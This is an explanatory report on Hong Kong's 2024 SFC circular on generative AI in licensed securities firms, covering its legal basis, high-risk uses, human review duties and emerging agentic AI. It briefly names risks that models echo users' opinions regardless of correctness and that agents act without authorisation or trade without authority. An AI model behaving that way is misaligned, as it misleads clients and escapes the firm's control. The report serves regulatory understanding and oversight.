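# Hong Kong's 2024 securities circular on generative AI: how it came about, its legal basis and its structure

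## The Securities and Futures Commission and the rules in force before generative AI

On 12 November 2024 the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), the statutory regulator of Hong Kong's securities and futures markets, sent the firms it licenses a circular on their use of generative AI language models. A circular is a letter in which the regulator explains how it interprets firms' duties and what it expects of them. *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024), by the law firm Clifford Chance, described the circular as guidance on how firms can meet their regulatory obligations when they adopt such models. Most of those obligations long predate the technology, and the circular is hard to follow without knowing them.

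The Financial Services and the Treasury Bureau (FSTB) is the Hong Kong government department responsible for financial policy. Its *Policy Statement on Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Market* defines generative AI as models that learn complex patterns from data and create new content resembling it, such as text, images, audio or video. An AI language model, or "AI LM" in the circular, takes a request in ordinary language and replies in text. Chatbots are the familiar example, but securities firms also use these models to summarise information, draft research reports, look for investment signals and write computer code.

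### Who answers to the SFC

According to the SFC's *Licensing Handbook*, anyone who carries on a "regulated activity" in these markets, such as dealing in securities, advising on them or managing assets, needs a licence or registration unless an exemption applies. Operating without a required licence or registration is a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. A company that holds a licence is called a licensed corporation, and typical examples are brokers, asset managers, private equity firms and hedge funds.

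The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) authorises and supervises banks under the Banking Ordinance, to protect depositors and keep the banking system stable. A bank that also deals in securities or advises on them must register with the SFC as a "registered institution", but the HKMA still supervises it day to day. According to the HKMA's *Supervision of Regulated Activities of SFC-Registered Authorized Institutions* (2025), the SFC is ultimately responsible for regulating this business, and the HKMA holds banks to standards equivalent to those for licensed corporations. The main exceptions are capital and the handling of client money, which banking rules already cover. The HKMA can also add its own requirements, and in 2024 it issued a separate circular on generative AI in services to bank customers. The SFC addressed its November 2024 circular to licensed corporations.

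### From the Ordinance down to circulars

The Securities and Futures Ordinance, in force since 1 April 2003, is the statute at the top of the hierarchy. It sets the test for a licence and gives the SFC its disciplinary powers. Subsidiary legislation ranks below it and consists of rules under the Ordinance that bind firms as law. The Financial Resources Rules, for example, fix the minimum capital that a licensed corporation must hold.

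Codes and guidelines form the next tier. The SFC's *Codes and guidelines* page lists two powers to issue them. Section 169 of the Ordinance allows the SFC to publish codes of conduct on the practices and standards it expects of firms and their representatives. Section 399 more broadly allows it to issue codes and guidelines on any of its functions or on how the Ordinance operates. These documents are not subsidiary legislation, and failing to comply with one does not by itself make a firm liable to legal proceedings. The SFC's *Code of Conduct* (2024), the most important of them, states in its introductory notes that it "does not have the force of law".

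The SFC consulted on extending the statutory remedy of injunctions and other orders to breaches of its codes and guidelines. In August 2023 it decided not to proceed for the time being because the consultation had raised complex issues, according to National Law Review's *SFC Publishes Long-Awaited Conclusions on Enforcement-Related Reform Proposals*.

Circulars rank lowest, alongside the SFC's published answers to frequently asked questions. The HKMA describes both as further guidance, or as reminders to comply with requirements the SFC has already set. A circular therefore has no legal force of its own, and its authority comes from the rules it explains.

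Courts need not accept the SFC's reading of the statute. *SFC Guidance On Requirements For Licensing Under The Law* (Loh and Zhao, 2010) discusses *Ng Chiu Mui v Securities and Futures Commission*, in which the SFC had disciplined two people at a Hong Kong foreign exchange firm for helping an unlicensed New Zealand affiliate to do business. One issue was whether the affiliate had actively marketed its services in Hong Kong, which the SFC had addressed in answers published on its website. The Securities and Futures Appeals Tribunal declined to treat those answers as "any more than straws in the interpretative wind", and the Court of Appeal upheld that approach in May 2010. Loh and Zhao conclude that following SFC guidance does not fully protect a firm, because a private litigant or a prosecutor may read the law differently and the SFC may change its position.

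The ruling matters less for a circular about good practice. A dispute over whether a firm tested its chatbot properly would depend on whether the firm took enough care, and seldom on the meaning of a section of the Ordinance. The SFC decides in the first instance whether the firm's care was sufficient.

### What a breach can lead to

The SFC can discipline a firm for misconduct or because it finds that the firm is not "fit and proper" to hold its licence, and its codes are relevant to both grounds. Under section 193 of the Ordinance, misconduct includes conduct that the SFC considers prejudicial to the investing public or the public interest, and the SFC must have regard to the applicable codes and guidelines before it forms that opinion. Paragraph 1.4 of the Code requires the SFC, when it assesses fitness, to consider whether a breach reflects badly on the firm. The same paragraph makes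 the Code admissible as evidence in court proceedings under the Ordinance, and a court must take any relevant provision into account.

A breach of the SFC's *Code of Conduct* does not automatically lead to discipline. In its published answers on the Code, the SFC was asked about a firm that repeatedly fails to time-stamp its records. It replied that non-compliance generally means falling below its expectations, and that its response depends on all the circumstances, such as whether the breach was intentional, whether investor protection is at stake and what the firm did to put things right.

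Paragraph 1.4 applies to the Code and does not mention circulars, but circulars still count indirectly in disciplinary decisions. The SFC's *Disciplinary proceedings*, a guide last updated on 16 November 2026, lists whether the regulator has issued guidance on the conduct in question among the factors it weighs when deciding whether to act and how severely. A firm that let an unchecked chatbot advise clients in 2023 could have argued that nobody had told it which checks to run, but that argument has been much weaker since the SFC issued its generative AI circular in November 2024.

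The SFC sometimes states the connection explicitly. In its *Circular to licensed corporations* on account opening, the SFC tied senior management's duties to the Code and to its internal control guidelines, and warned that failing to fulfil those duties may call fitness into question.

The SFC can issue a private or public reprimand, suspend or revoke a licence in whole or in part, and bar a person from applying for a new one. It can also impose a fine of up to HK$10 million or three times the profit gained or loss avoided, whichever is higher. It can penalise directors and "Managers-In-Charge" as well as the firm. Managers-In-Charge are the individuals principally responsible for core functions such as risk management, compliance and information technology. The SFC set out that category in a circular of December 2016, which suggests how much a circular can change in practice.

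A firm normally has 30 days to respond to a notice of proposed disciplinary action. It can then appeal to the tribunal within 21 days of the decision. It can appeal the tribunal's ruling to the Court of Appeal, but only on points of law.

### The duties behind the circular

*Helpful Guidance on Managing AI-Related Cybersecurity Risks from Hong Kong’s SFC* (2024), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, presents the circular as the SFC's view of the risks of AI language models and its expectations of licensed corporations. The SFC seldom names the older rules behind those expectations. Of the older instruments discussed here, the SFC cites only a set of notification rules by name in the body of the circular. The other links between older provisions and particular AI duties are inferences from shared wording or subject matter, and some are much firmer than others.

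The broadest of the older duties is the fit and proper test. The SFC's *Fit and Proper Guidelines* (2022) describe a fit and proper person as one who is "financially sound, competent, honest, reputable and reliable". Section 129 of the Ordinance requires the SFC to consider matters including finances, qualifications, reputation and the ability to carry on the activity competently, honestly and fairly. The SFC may also consider whether a firm has effective internal controls and risk management systems. It is unlikely to regard a firm as competent without systems to manage risk, avoid conflicts of interest and leave a proper audit trail. Applicants must prove that they are fit and proper, and must remain so for as long as they hold the licence.

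Paragraph 4.1 of the Code also requires a firm to ensure that the people it employs to conduct business are fit and proper and have suitable training or experience. In the circular, the SFC likewise expects "fit and proper staff" with competence in AI, data science and model risk management to oversee the models.

The Code of Conduct begins with nine general principles, and three of them appear to carry most of the circular:

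- **Diligence (General Principle 2).** A firm should show "due skill, care and diligence" in its business, and should serve both its clients' best interests and the integrity of the market. The circular contains the same formula for choosing an outside supplier of an AI model.
- **Capabilities (General Principle 3).** A firm should have, and use effectively, the resources and procedures it needs to do its business properly. Almost the same sentence opens the circular's first core principle, on senior management.
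- **Responsibility of senior management (General Principle 9).** Senior managers bear primary responsibility for standards of conduct and proper procedures, and an individual's share depends partly on that person's actual or apparent authority. This supports the duty to oversee a model from development to retirement.

Another SFC circular strengthens the inference about suppliers. On 25 November 2024, less than two weeks after the AI circular, the SFC sent asset managers a circular on companies that sell environmental, social and governance ratings. It expressly based the duty to take care over third-party providers on General Principles 2 and 3.

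The suitability rule in paragraph 5.2 of the Code matters most for AI that gives investment advice. A firm that recommends a product to a client must ensure that the recommendation is reasonably suitable for that client, given what the firm knows about the client and what it would have learned through due diligence. Paragraph 3.4 adds that advice should rest on thorough analysis and take account of available alternatives. A language model can produce a fluent recommendation without meeting either standard. In the circular, the SFC generally treats investment advice, recommendations and research for clients as high-risk uses, partly because faulty output could lead a firm to recommend unsuitable products. Paragraph 5.2 addresses the same problem, although the circular's main text does not refer to it.

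Under paragraph 2.1, which also predates the circular, a firm that advises or acts for a client should ensure that the information it provides is accurate and not misleading. The paragraph makes no exception for machine-written information. It is probably a basis for the later duty to have a person check a model's answers in high-risk uses, and perhaps for the warning to clients that AI output may be wrong.

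Paragraph 4.3 of the Code requires internal control procedures that can reasonably be expected to protect the firm and its clients from financial loss arising from fraud, other dishonest acts, professional misconduct or omissions. The SFC says in its answers on the *Code of Conduct* that it generally expects these procedures to be in writing. The Management, Supervision and Internal Control Guidelines of April 2003 cover internal controls in more detail, including segregation of duties, information management and risk management. The circular appears to extend segregation of duties to AI models by requiring that, where practicable, the people who build a model be separate from those who validate it. The circular's cybersecurity and record-keeping duties also fit under these guidelines.

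The Securities and Futures (Licensing and Registration) (Information) Rules require firms to tell the SFC if the nature of their business changes significantly, or if they significantly change the kinds of service they offer. These rules are subsidiary legislation, so the duty has the force of law. In the circular, the SFC explicitly reminded firms planning high-risk uses of AI to comply with it. The SFC did not say that every high-risk use counts as a significant change, so each firm has to judge whether its own plans do.

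### Earlier rules for algorithms and automated advice

The SFC had also written rules for software that acts with little human involvement. Part 18 of the Code covers electronic trading, and three of its paragraphs deal with algorithmic trading, in which a program generates or places orders. They cover the qualifications of the people involved, system testing and risk management. Schedule 7 adds requirements for firms that trade electronically. The circular covers these topics again as staff competence, model validation and ongoing monitoring, although a trading algorithm is easier to test than a chatbot that may answer the same question in several ways.

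Rules on online advice came later, in the Guidelines on Online Distribution and Advisory Platforms, which took effect on 6 July 2019 after a three-month extension, according to the SFC's *Guidelines* list. They apply to platforms that sell investment products or advise on them online, including "robo-advisers", which use algorithms to produce recommendations. A firm that used a language model in such a platform would have been subject to these guidelines well before November 2024.

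International guidance pointed the same way. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, published recommendations in September 2021 on the use of AI and machine learning by market intermediaries and asset managers. It advised regulators to require:

- senior managers with designated responsibility for AI
- testing and continuous monitoring of algorithms
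- staff with adequate skills
- oversight of outside providers
- meaningful disclosure to clients
- controls on data quality and bias

The guidance is not binding on IOSCO's members. All six measures nevertheless have counterparts in the SFC's circular.

On 28 October 2024, two weeks before the circular, the FSTB said that the SFC's existing rules already covered the potential risks of AI and were in line with IOSCO's recommendations. It probably meant the 2021 recommendations, though it did not name them. Those predate the public release of generative AI products in 2022, so being in line with them is weak evidence that the SFC's rules dealt adequately with problems particular to language models. By then IOSCO had set up a working group on emerging AI technology. The SFC was taking part and would consider, based on the group's findings, whether licensed firms needed further guidance.

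## From the first warning in June 2023 to the circular of 12 November 2024

The SFC first publicly warned firms about generative AI on 5 June 2023, 17 months before the circular. Its chief executive, Julia Leung, gave the warning in her keynote speech at the annual conference of the Hong Kong Investment Funds Association. The speech, *Reflect, Reset And Refocus*, was about Hong Kong's prospects as an asset management centre, and AI was one of several topics.

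Leung had asked a chatbot which investment strategy works when interest rates are high. It suggested short-term bonds, dividend-paying stocks, value stocks, cash and diversification. According to finews.asia's *SFC Open to Fund Tokenization in the Future*, Leung called the answer "classic but unremarkable" and said that AI merely averages past experience, which makes human judgement more valuable in strategic decisions. Castagnone's *Hong Kong finance sector on the hook to deploy AI responsibly* reported that Leung also told asset managers they need not fear for their jobs.

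Leung then said what the SFC expected of firms that use AI. KPMG's *Hong Kong Regulator reminds industry to ensure Generative AI is used responsibly* (2023) lists the main points, and the six below all return in the circular:

| Leung's speech, June 2023 | The SFC's circular, November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Test AI thoroughly before deployment | Validate a model before approving it and after material changes, and test the whole system from the user's input to the output |
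| Watch the quality of the data | Ensure the quality of training data, and identify and reduce biases that could materially affect the use |
| Have qualified staff manage AI tools | Have staff in business, risk, compliance and technology roles who are competent in AI, data science and model risk |
| Provide senior management oversight and sound governance | Provide that oversight throughout the model's life, from design to retirement |
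| Take the output "with a grain of salt" | In high-risk uses, have a person check the output for accuracy before it reaches the user |
| Expect the SFC to hold the firm responsible, "not the AI" | Remain accountable for the output, whatever safeguards the firm adopts |

KPMG's list of expectations from the speech does not include protection against cyberattacks or checks on outside suppliers of models. Both became major parts of the circular.

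KPMG's briefing also suggests that the SFC had published little AI-specific material by mid-2023. KPMG cited only the speech for the SFC's expectations, whereas for banks it cited two HKMA circulars from November 2019 that covered model validation, auditability and oversight of vendors. Leung later told a finance summit that Hong Kong's regulators allowed only responsible use of AI and that the SFC was considering how to reduce the risks, according to The Standard.

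### Other Hong Kong bodies in 2024

Several other authorities published guidance before the SFC did. The FSTB notes that in 2023 the Insurance Authority explained the responsibilities of insurers and intermediaries that use chatbots. In February 2024 the Mandatory Provident Fund Schemes Authority, which regulates Hong Kong's compulsory pension schemes, issued a circular on robo-advice.

The Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data published *Artificial Intelligence: Model Personal Data Protection Framework* on 11 June 2024. It recommends practices for organisations in any sector that buy, implement and use AI, including generative AI, so that they comply with Hong Kong's privacy ordinance. Five months later, the SFC told licensed corporations to have "due regard" for the framework.

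The HKMA took two steps in August 2024. On 13 August the HKMA and Cyberport, a Hong Kong technology hub, launched a generative AI "sandbox", in which banks could try out new uses under controlled conditions with technical help and feedback from supervisors. (The SFC joined an expanded version in 2026.)

The second step was HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a circular of 19 August on applications that deal directly with bank customers, such as chatbots. It built on one of the 2019 circulars. According to Shen, in *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines*, boards and senior management should remain accountable for all decisions and processes driven by generative AI. The HKMA also told banks to:

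- prevent unfair bias against any customer or group, for example by using representative data or having a person review the results
- let customers opt out of generative AI while an application is at an early stage, and have staff intervene on request as far as possible
- give customers a way to ask for a review of AI decisions if an opt-out is not feasible
- tell customers that they are using generative AI, what it is for and what its limitations are

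Like this list, the SFC's circular addresses disclosure, bias and human review, but its main text gives clients no right to opt out. It also covers internal uses of AI connected with a firm's regulated activities, whereas the HKMA's covers only customer-facing applications.

### The policy statement of 28 October 2024

The government set out its own position in the policy statement of 28 October 2024. The FSTB adopted a "dual-track approach", under which the authorities promote AI in finance while addressing problems such as cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property. It gave three reasons for doing both: finance depends on data, AI is "double-edged", and the technology keeps producing new kinds of business.

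The FSTB described adoption as already high, citing a 2023 survey in which 38% of Hong Kong financial institutions had adopted generative AI, against a global average of 26%. The survey was by Finastra, which sells financial software, so the figures are only a rough guide. To encourage further use, the FSTB promoted the HKMA's sandbox and InvestLM, a language model that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology would offer to local financial firms along with computing resources and training.

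The FSTB wanted financial institutions to have an AI governance strategy and to follow a "risk-based approach" when they buy, use and manage AI systems, meaning that the types and extent of safeguards should be "proportionate to the levels of the risks". In the circular, the SFC applied a similar test to each use case, but added the materiality of the impact as a factor alongside the level of risk.

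Many of the safeguards the FSTB called for also reappeared in the circular, including human review of AI output, continuing checks for declining performance, protection against attacks on models, disclosure to customers and contingency plans in case a supplier fails. The FSTB also raised concerns about job losses and the difficulty small firms may have in accessing AI models, but the SFC left these out of the circular's main text.

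Paragraph 16(b) contained the SFC's commitment to issue a circular "by November 2024" reminding licensed corporations of the existing rules and of the opportunities and risks of generative AI. The FSTB tied any further guidance to the findings of IOSCO's AI working group.

IOSCO has since published two substantial documents. It released the first, *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), on 12 March 2025 and accepted comments until 11 April. The document surveyed how market participants use AI, the risks to investors and markets, and the steps firms had taken to manage them.

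The second was a toolkit for supervisors, published on 25 May 2026 after two years of work by IOSCO's Fintech Task Force, the working group's parent body. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) describes its three layers:

1. Risk areas that supervisors should consider.
2. Tools for overseeing governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting.
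3. Indicators for tracking how firms adopt AI, with methods for gathering the information.

The toolkit covers generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some autonomy). IOSCO produced a separate extract for use in on-site inspections. It then began reviewing industry practices, with a survey open to all stakeholders until 26 June 2026, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

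None of this obliges the SFC to change its circular. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the tools as non-binding and non-prescriptive, and IOSCO wrote them for regulators, not firms. But the SFC promised in 2024 to consider IOSCO's findings, which are now available.

### The terms of the circular

The SFC issued the circular 15 days after the policy statement. The circular drew on what the SFC called an "engagement exercise" with a cross-section of international and local licensed corporations. The SFC found firms using language models in the ways already described, from public chatbots to writing computer code. The circular's main text does not give the number of firms, the dates or the questions, or show how common each use was.

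The SFC acknowledged that financial institutions had used older forms of AI for decades, but it gave two main reasons for treating language models as riskier. They take instructions in everyday language, so a firm without technical expertise can start using one before it has put safeguards in place. Their replies also read as if a person had written them, so users may accept them without checking.

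The SFC then listed more specific dangers. A model may "hallucinate", giving a plausible but wrong answer. The SFC also counted as hallucination a model's tendency to echo the user's opinion whether or not it is correct. Models may reflect biases in their training data or design, and their performance may decline over time. Firms face greater risks of cyberattacks, leaks of confidential information, and breaches of privacy and intellectual property law. Because only a few companies supply the models, many firms could lose service at once if one supplier failed. Bias and declining performance also affect older AI, which fits the SFC's view that language models amplify existing risks as well as adding new ones.

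The circular took effect immediately, with no transition period. The SFC told firms to critically review their policies, procedures and internal controls. It recognised that some would need time to update them and promised a "pragmatic approach" to assessing compliance, but did not say when that approach would end. Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong's new SFC circular on GenAI Language Models* advised firms to start planning at once, particularly for high-risk uses, and to document their procedures properly.

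There appears to have been no public consultation. The circular mentions only the engagement exercise, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Issued SFC circular to licensed corporations on use of generative AI models* (2024), records only the adoption on 12 November. The SFC may have sought comments privately. According to DigiconAsia, the SFC "seems to have stepped back" from explicit standards for validating models after industry feedback and settled on "adequate validation". That would mean some firms or advisers saw an earlier draft, but DigiconAsia does not say who gave the feedback or when.

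### Reminder or new rule?

The FSTB had announced a reminder of existing rules, though it also said in the same statement that regulators' circulars would "provide guidance on how to manage the risks of generative AI". The SFC used stronger language in its circular, referring repeatedly to "requirements" and telling firms to ensure "full compliance" with them. In the main text it uses "reminded" only once, about the statutory duty to notify it of significant business changes.

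On 27 June 2024 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, issued a notice that is closer to a pure reminder. It told members that FINRA's rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Reminds Members of Regulatory Obligations When Using Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the notice creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones. The SFC's circular contains no such statement.

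The SFC's offer of leniency also suggests that it was asking for something new. If the circular had only repeated the old rules, firms that already complied with them would have had little to change. The offer is not conclusive evidence, because a firm may need time to write down how it applies an old duty to a new technology.

Some of the duties are newer than others. Competent staff, effective controls and care in choosing suppliers all have clear precedents in the Code of Conduct. Other duties are much more specific and do not appear in the Code's general principles. Firms should test whether a model's answers change when a user rewords the same question, and should keep an inventory of suppliers' software for cybersecurity monitoring. In high-risk uses, they should tell clients that they are dealing with AI at every interaction, not just once at the start. The SFC could argue that due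 care requires these steps when a firm uses a language model, and that argument is their only legal basis.

Law firms described the circular in different ways, and some used the language of both guidance and obligation:

- **Guidance.** Clifford Chance treated it as help in complying with existing obligations. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* called it "comprehensive guidelines and expectations". MinterEllison's *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI* says that the SFC "reminds" firms of the risks.
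- **Guidance with new content.** Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) refers to "new requirements" despite its title, and predicts that the circular will influence other financial regulators. Loh (2024) described guidance that sets "regulatory standards". Linklaters called it "new guidance", but advised firms to look for gaps between their policies and the circular and to expect additional costs.
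- **Binding rules.** Freshfields' *Hong Kong financial regulators issue rules on the use of AI* (2024) called the circular "mandatory".

Freshfields is the outlier, and its reading is hard to defend as a statement of law. It describes the HKMA's AI circulars as "not legally binding" without explaining why the SFC's circular should be different. It also lists a duty to notify the SFC of any changes to an AI model, whereas the circular refers to significant changes in a firm's business or services.

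The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem from the labels. DigiconAsia warned that firms using generative AI must follow the circular or risk enforcement, and the SFC does consider its published guidance when it disciplines firms. The circular is best read as a set of new, detailed benchmarks for old duties. A firm that departs from a benchmark does not automatically break the law, but it should be able to explain why its own approach was careful enough.

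In a 2026 circular on cyberattacks that use AI, the SFC told firms to take the 2024 core principles into account in their cybersecurity and incident-handling arrangements, according to Charltons' *New SFC Requirements for Cybersecurity to Counter AI-enabled Cyber Threats*.

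## Who is covered and how the duties scale with risk

The circular consists of a main text and an appendix. The main text runs in this order:

1. The context: how firms use language models, and why the SFC thinks these models need more care than older AI.
2. The risks, from wrong or biased output to dependence on a few suppliers.
3. The scope.
4. The risk-based approach, including the category of high-risk uses.
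5. The four core principles.
6. The duty to notify the SFC of certain changes.
7. The effective date and the SFC's approach to compliance.

The SFC's *Leading financial market transformation through technology and ESG*, a chapter of its 2024–25 annual report, describes the circular's four core principles, which cover the duties of senior managers, the risks of the models, the protection of systems and data, and the risks of relying on outside suppliers. A&O Shearman notes that the list of risk factors in the circular's appendix is not exhaustive. Firms should consider every risk relevant to their own uses, so working through the appendix may not be enough.

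The SFC defines high-risk uses in the part on the risk-based approach but puts the extra safeguards these uses require later, under the principle on model risk management, so a quick reader can miss the safeguards.

### Which models and which uses

The circular applies to licensed corporations that offer "services or functionality" provided by a language model, or by a third-party product built on one, in relation to their regulated activities. It applies whether the model comes from the firm itself, another company in its group, an outside supplier or an open-source project. A Hong Kong broker is therefore still covered if its head office in another country chose the model. The broker may leave tasks such as validation to a group company, but it remains responsible for its own compliance.

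The circular covers internal uses despite the word "offer". MinterEllison's list of examples from the circular includes finding investment signals and writing computer code, which clients rarely see.

The link to regulated activities excludes some uses. The circular applies when a broker's analysts use a chatbot to summarise company results, but probably not when its personnel department uses the same chatbot to draft job advertisements. A firm that gives all its staff one general-purpose assistant will have difficulty enforcing that distinction, and may find it simpler to treat the whole tool as covered. A conventional statistical model that predicts prices from numerical data is not a language model, so only the older rules apply to it.

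### High-risk uses

A firm may apply all the requirements, including the core principles, in a way "commensurate with the materiality of the impact and the level of risk" of the particular use. The main text does not define these terms, but the natural reading is that a firm should consider how much harm a failure would do and how likely a failure is.

The SFC generally regards a use as high-risk if the model provides investment recommendations, investment advice or investment research to investors or clients. It was concerned about unsuitable recommendations, and also that faulty output could misinform investors who are making their own decisions.

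Uses outside the SFC's general description can also be high-risk. Senior management should have a governance framework for identifying high-risk uses, and that framework should consider how clients could suffer if the output were inaccurate or inappropriate. For example, a fund manager might use a model to find investment signals. The output goes to the manager and not to clients, so this use falls outside the general description. But if the manager trades on a false signal, clients lose money, and a firm that relies heavily on the model for such decisions would have good reason to classify the use as high-risk.

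For high-risk uses, the SFC expects at least four extra measures:

- **Validation for factual accuracy.** The firm should validate and monitor the model so as to raise its factual accuracy to a level that suits the use.
- **A human in the loop.** A person should review the output for factual accuracy "before relaying it to the user". The purpose is to catch hallucinations.
- **Tests with reworded prompts.** Language models may give different answers to questions that mean the same thing. A firm could ask whether a bond fund suits "a retired client" and then whether it suits "someone who has stopped working", and compare the replies.
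- **Repeated disclosure.** Any language model in a client interface needs a prominent notice that the client is dealing with AI and that its output may be wrong. In high-risk uses the firm should repeat the notice at every interaction.

A firm planning a high-risk use should also check whether the Information Rules require it to notify the SFC. The SFC encourages such firms to discuss their plans with it as early as possible, preferably while still planning and developing the business.

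### How far a firm can relax human review

Human review is the most demanding of the four measures, and the main text contains no express exception or qualification to it. The SFC qualified several other duties. Firms should separate the people who build a model from those who validate it "where practicable", and should test the model against attacks "to the extent practicable". Factual accuracy need only reach a level that suits the use.

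A firm that wants a lighter check therefore has to rely on the general proportionality clause, which covers every requirement in the circular. The firm might argue, for example, that a two-line summary of research it has already published needs only a quick look. Having no review at all would be much harder to justify, since the SFC classed these uses as high-risk because their errors can harm clients. Checking a sample of answers afterwards is also hard to reconcile with a duty to review output before the user receives it.

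A chatbot cannot give investment advice in seconds if an employee must first check each reply, so a firm that follows the human-review measure literally will use the model to draft advice for a human adviser to check and send. The circular's main text does not specify what qualifications the reviewer needs or how thorough the check must be. A hurried employee who approves hundreds of drafts a day might satisfy the wording while catching few mistakes.

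The SFC considers it critical that firms keep testing and monitoring high-risk models even when a person reviews their output, because new models and upgrades may behave unexpectedly.

### How far the firm changes the model

The duties also grow with how much work a firm does on the model. The SFC divides a model's life into two stages. Model Development covers design, implementation, customisation, training, testing and calibration. Model Management covers validation, approval, ongoing review and monitoring, use and decommissioning. Every firm the circular covers must carry out Model Management, but the Model Development requirements apply only to firms that develop, customise, refine or enhance a model.

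A firm can cross that threshold without training a model of its own. The SFC's examples include:

- fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data
- retrieval augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model to draw on
- content filtering, which blocks certain inputs or outputs
- connecting a supplier's model to external tools, such as software that manages prompts

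Off-the-shelf use is exempt from the Model Development requirements. A firm remains exempt if it only sets basic parameters such as "temperature", which controls how much the model's wording varies, or adds notices for users. It may also freeze the underlying model, so that the model's internal settings no longer change, as long as the firm does not develop or customise the model further. A firm is also exempt if it connects an off-the-shelf product to a language model without customising the other parts of the system.

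Above the threshold, the main addition is the separation of roles, which covers the people who approve and monitor the model as well as those who validate it. The firm should also document its testing and calibration.

It is unclear whether a firm using an off-the-shelf product must test the whole system from the user's input to the output. The SFC wants firms to do this, but it lists "testing" under Model Development, so such a firm could argue that the duty does not apply to it. The argument is weak in practice, because the firm still has to validate the product and probably couldn't do that properly without testing it from end to end.

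The threshold can also separate firms whose tools look almost identical. Suppose one firm buys a research assistant with document retrieval built in and changes nothing, while another buys a plain model and adds retrieval itself. On a natural reading, only the second firm has done Model Development. That makes some sense, since the second firm made design choices that someone else should check. But a badly built retrieval system poses much the same danger to the first firm's clients, whose protection depends on how well the firm validates the product and examines its supplier.

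The two tests are independent. A chatbot that advises clients is high-risk even without any Model Development, and a heavily customised tool for internal filing may be low-risk.

### An invented example: one broker and three tools

A hypothetical Hong Kong broker uses three generative AI tools. Its staff summarise company announcements with an unmodified product from an outside supplier. Its clients ask a chatbot about balances, fees and settlement dates, and the broker has added a filter to stop the chatbot from discussing investments. Its analysts draft client research using a model that the broker has connected to a library of company filings.

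| | Summary tool | Account chatbot | Research tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk use | Probably not | Probably not, if it keeps to account questions | Yes |
| Model Development | No | Yes, because of the filter | Yes, because of the retrieval system |
| Validation, approval and monitoring | Expected, in proportion to the risk | Expected, in proportion to the risk | Expected, with the aim of improving factual accuracy |
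| Separation of developers and validators | Does not arise | Expected where practicable | Expected where practicable |
| Human review before the user sees the output | No specific duty | No specific duty | Expected |
| Tests with reworded prompts | No specific duty | No specific duty | Expected |
| Notice to clients | None, because clients do not use it | Prominent notice in the chat window | At every interaction, if clients use the tool directly |

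The broker has the fewest duties for the summary tool, but it should still guard against hallucinations, check the supplier and stop staff from entering confidential client data without proper controls. If an analyst copies a summary into a note for clients, the output becomes part of investment research and the high-risk measures apply.

The threshold is awkward here because the broker took on Model Development by adding the filter to make its chatbot safer. Leaving the filter out would be a poor way to avoid that work, because a client who asks about fees may go on to ask whether to sell a particular share. If the chatbot answers, the broker is providing investment advice through a model with no human reviewer.

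Almost all the duties apply to the research tool. The analyst who checks each draft against the filings can serve as the human in the loop. If clients receive only the finished report, they never interact with the model, so the duty to repeat the notice seems not to apply. If the broker later lets clients question the tool directly in its app, the broker will need to show a notice at each interaction and have a person check each answer before the client sees it.

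### Human review and agentic AI

The human-review measure suits a model that writes text for someone to read. Agentic AI can also use data or tools and take authorised actions with limited human instruction, according to *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点* (2026), a report in the mainland newspaper Securities Times (证券时报).

Suppose the invented broker turns its research tool into an agent that searches for filings, extracts figures, runs a valuation, writes a report and emails it to clients. If the agent picks up a wrong share count in the second step, an analyst who reads only the final draft may miss it, because every later figure will be consistent with it. Checking each step would catch more errors but would remove much of the benefit of automation. A review for factual accuracy would also not catch an accurate email sent to the wrong clients. Nor would it show whether an agent that places orders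 had authority to trade, which may be the main concern.

The SFC has evidence that some large firms already use such systems. On 2 November 2026 it published its first survey of AI adoption and readiness at large institutions. According to 智通财经's *香港证监会：人工智能应用日益普及* (2026), from a Chinese financial news service, the SFC surveyed 20 large financial institutions with 78 affiliated licensed corporations in Hong Kong in July and August. It found that:

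- 30% used agentic AI in their business operations and another 25% were piloting it
- 95% expected to deploy AI faster over the next 12 months
- 90% had connected AI tools to their internal systems
- 90% were using the most advanced models for cyber defence or evaluating them for it

The firms used agentic AI mainly to retrieve data, prepare content, develop software and run operational workflows, and for some trading-related activities. Autonomy and human involvement varied, so the 30% figure does not mean that nearly a third of these institutions let AI trade unsupervised. Some of the connections to internal systems probably involve enough customisation to count as Model Development under the 2024 circular.

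The percentages are based on only 20 institutions, so 30% is six and 25% is five, and one different answer would move a result by five percentage points. The 78 affiliates add little to the sample because companies in one group often share systems and policies. The survey is good evidence that agentic AI has reached several of Hong Kong's large institutions, but not of how common the technology is among small brokers and fund managers, which may have less money and fewer specialists to oversee it. Even the large institutions reported skill shortages, limited data, uncertain business value and difficulty moving pilots into full operation.

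东方财富网's *香港金融服务业人工智能应用* (2026) reports on a broader study by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research, which found that 90% of financial institutions used generative AI or planned to, up from 75% in 2025. The 90% includes firms that only had plans and covers generative AI in general, so it does not confirm the SFC's figures on agents.

### The planned guidance

At Hong Kong FinTech Week, on the day the survey appeared, Leung said that it was impractical for people to review every intermediate step, according to 金融界's *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升* (2026). Leung said the SFC would issue additional guidance on agentic AI as appropriate, setting out principles for more autonomous uses and keeping people accountable for the whole workflow. Agents change the nature and scale of the risk, Leung said, because they can compound errors over many steps, act without authorisation and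 unintentionally disrupt other institutions.

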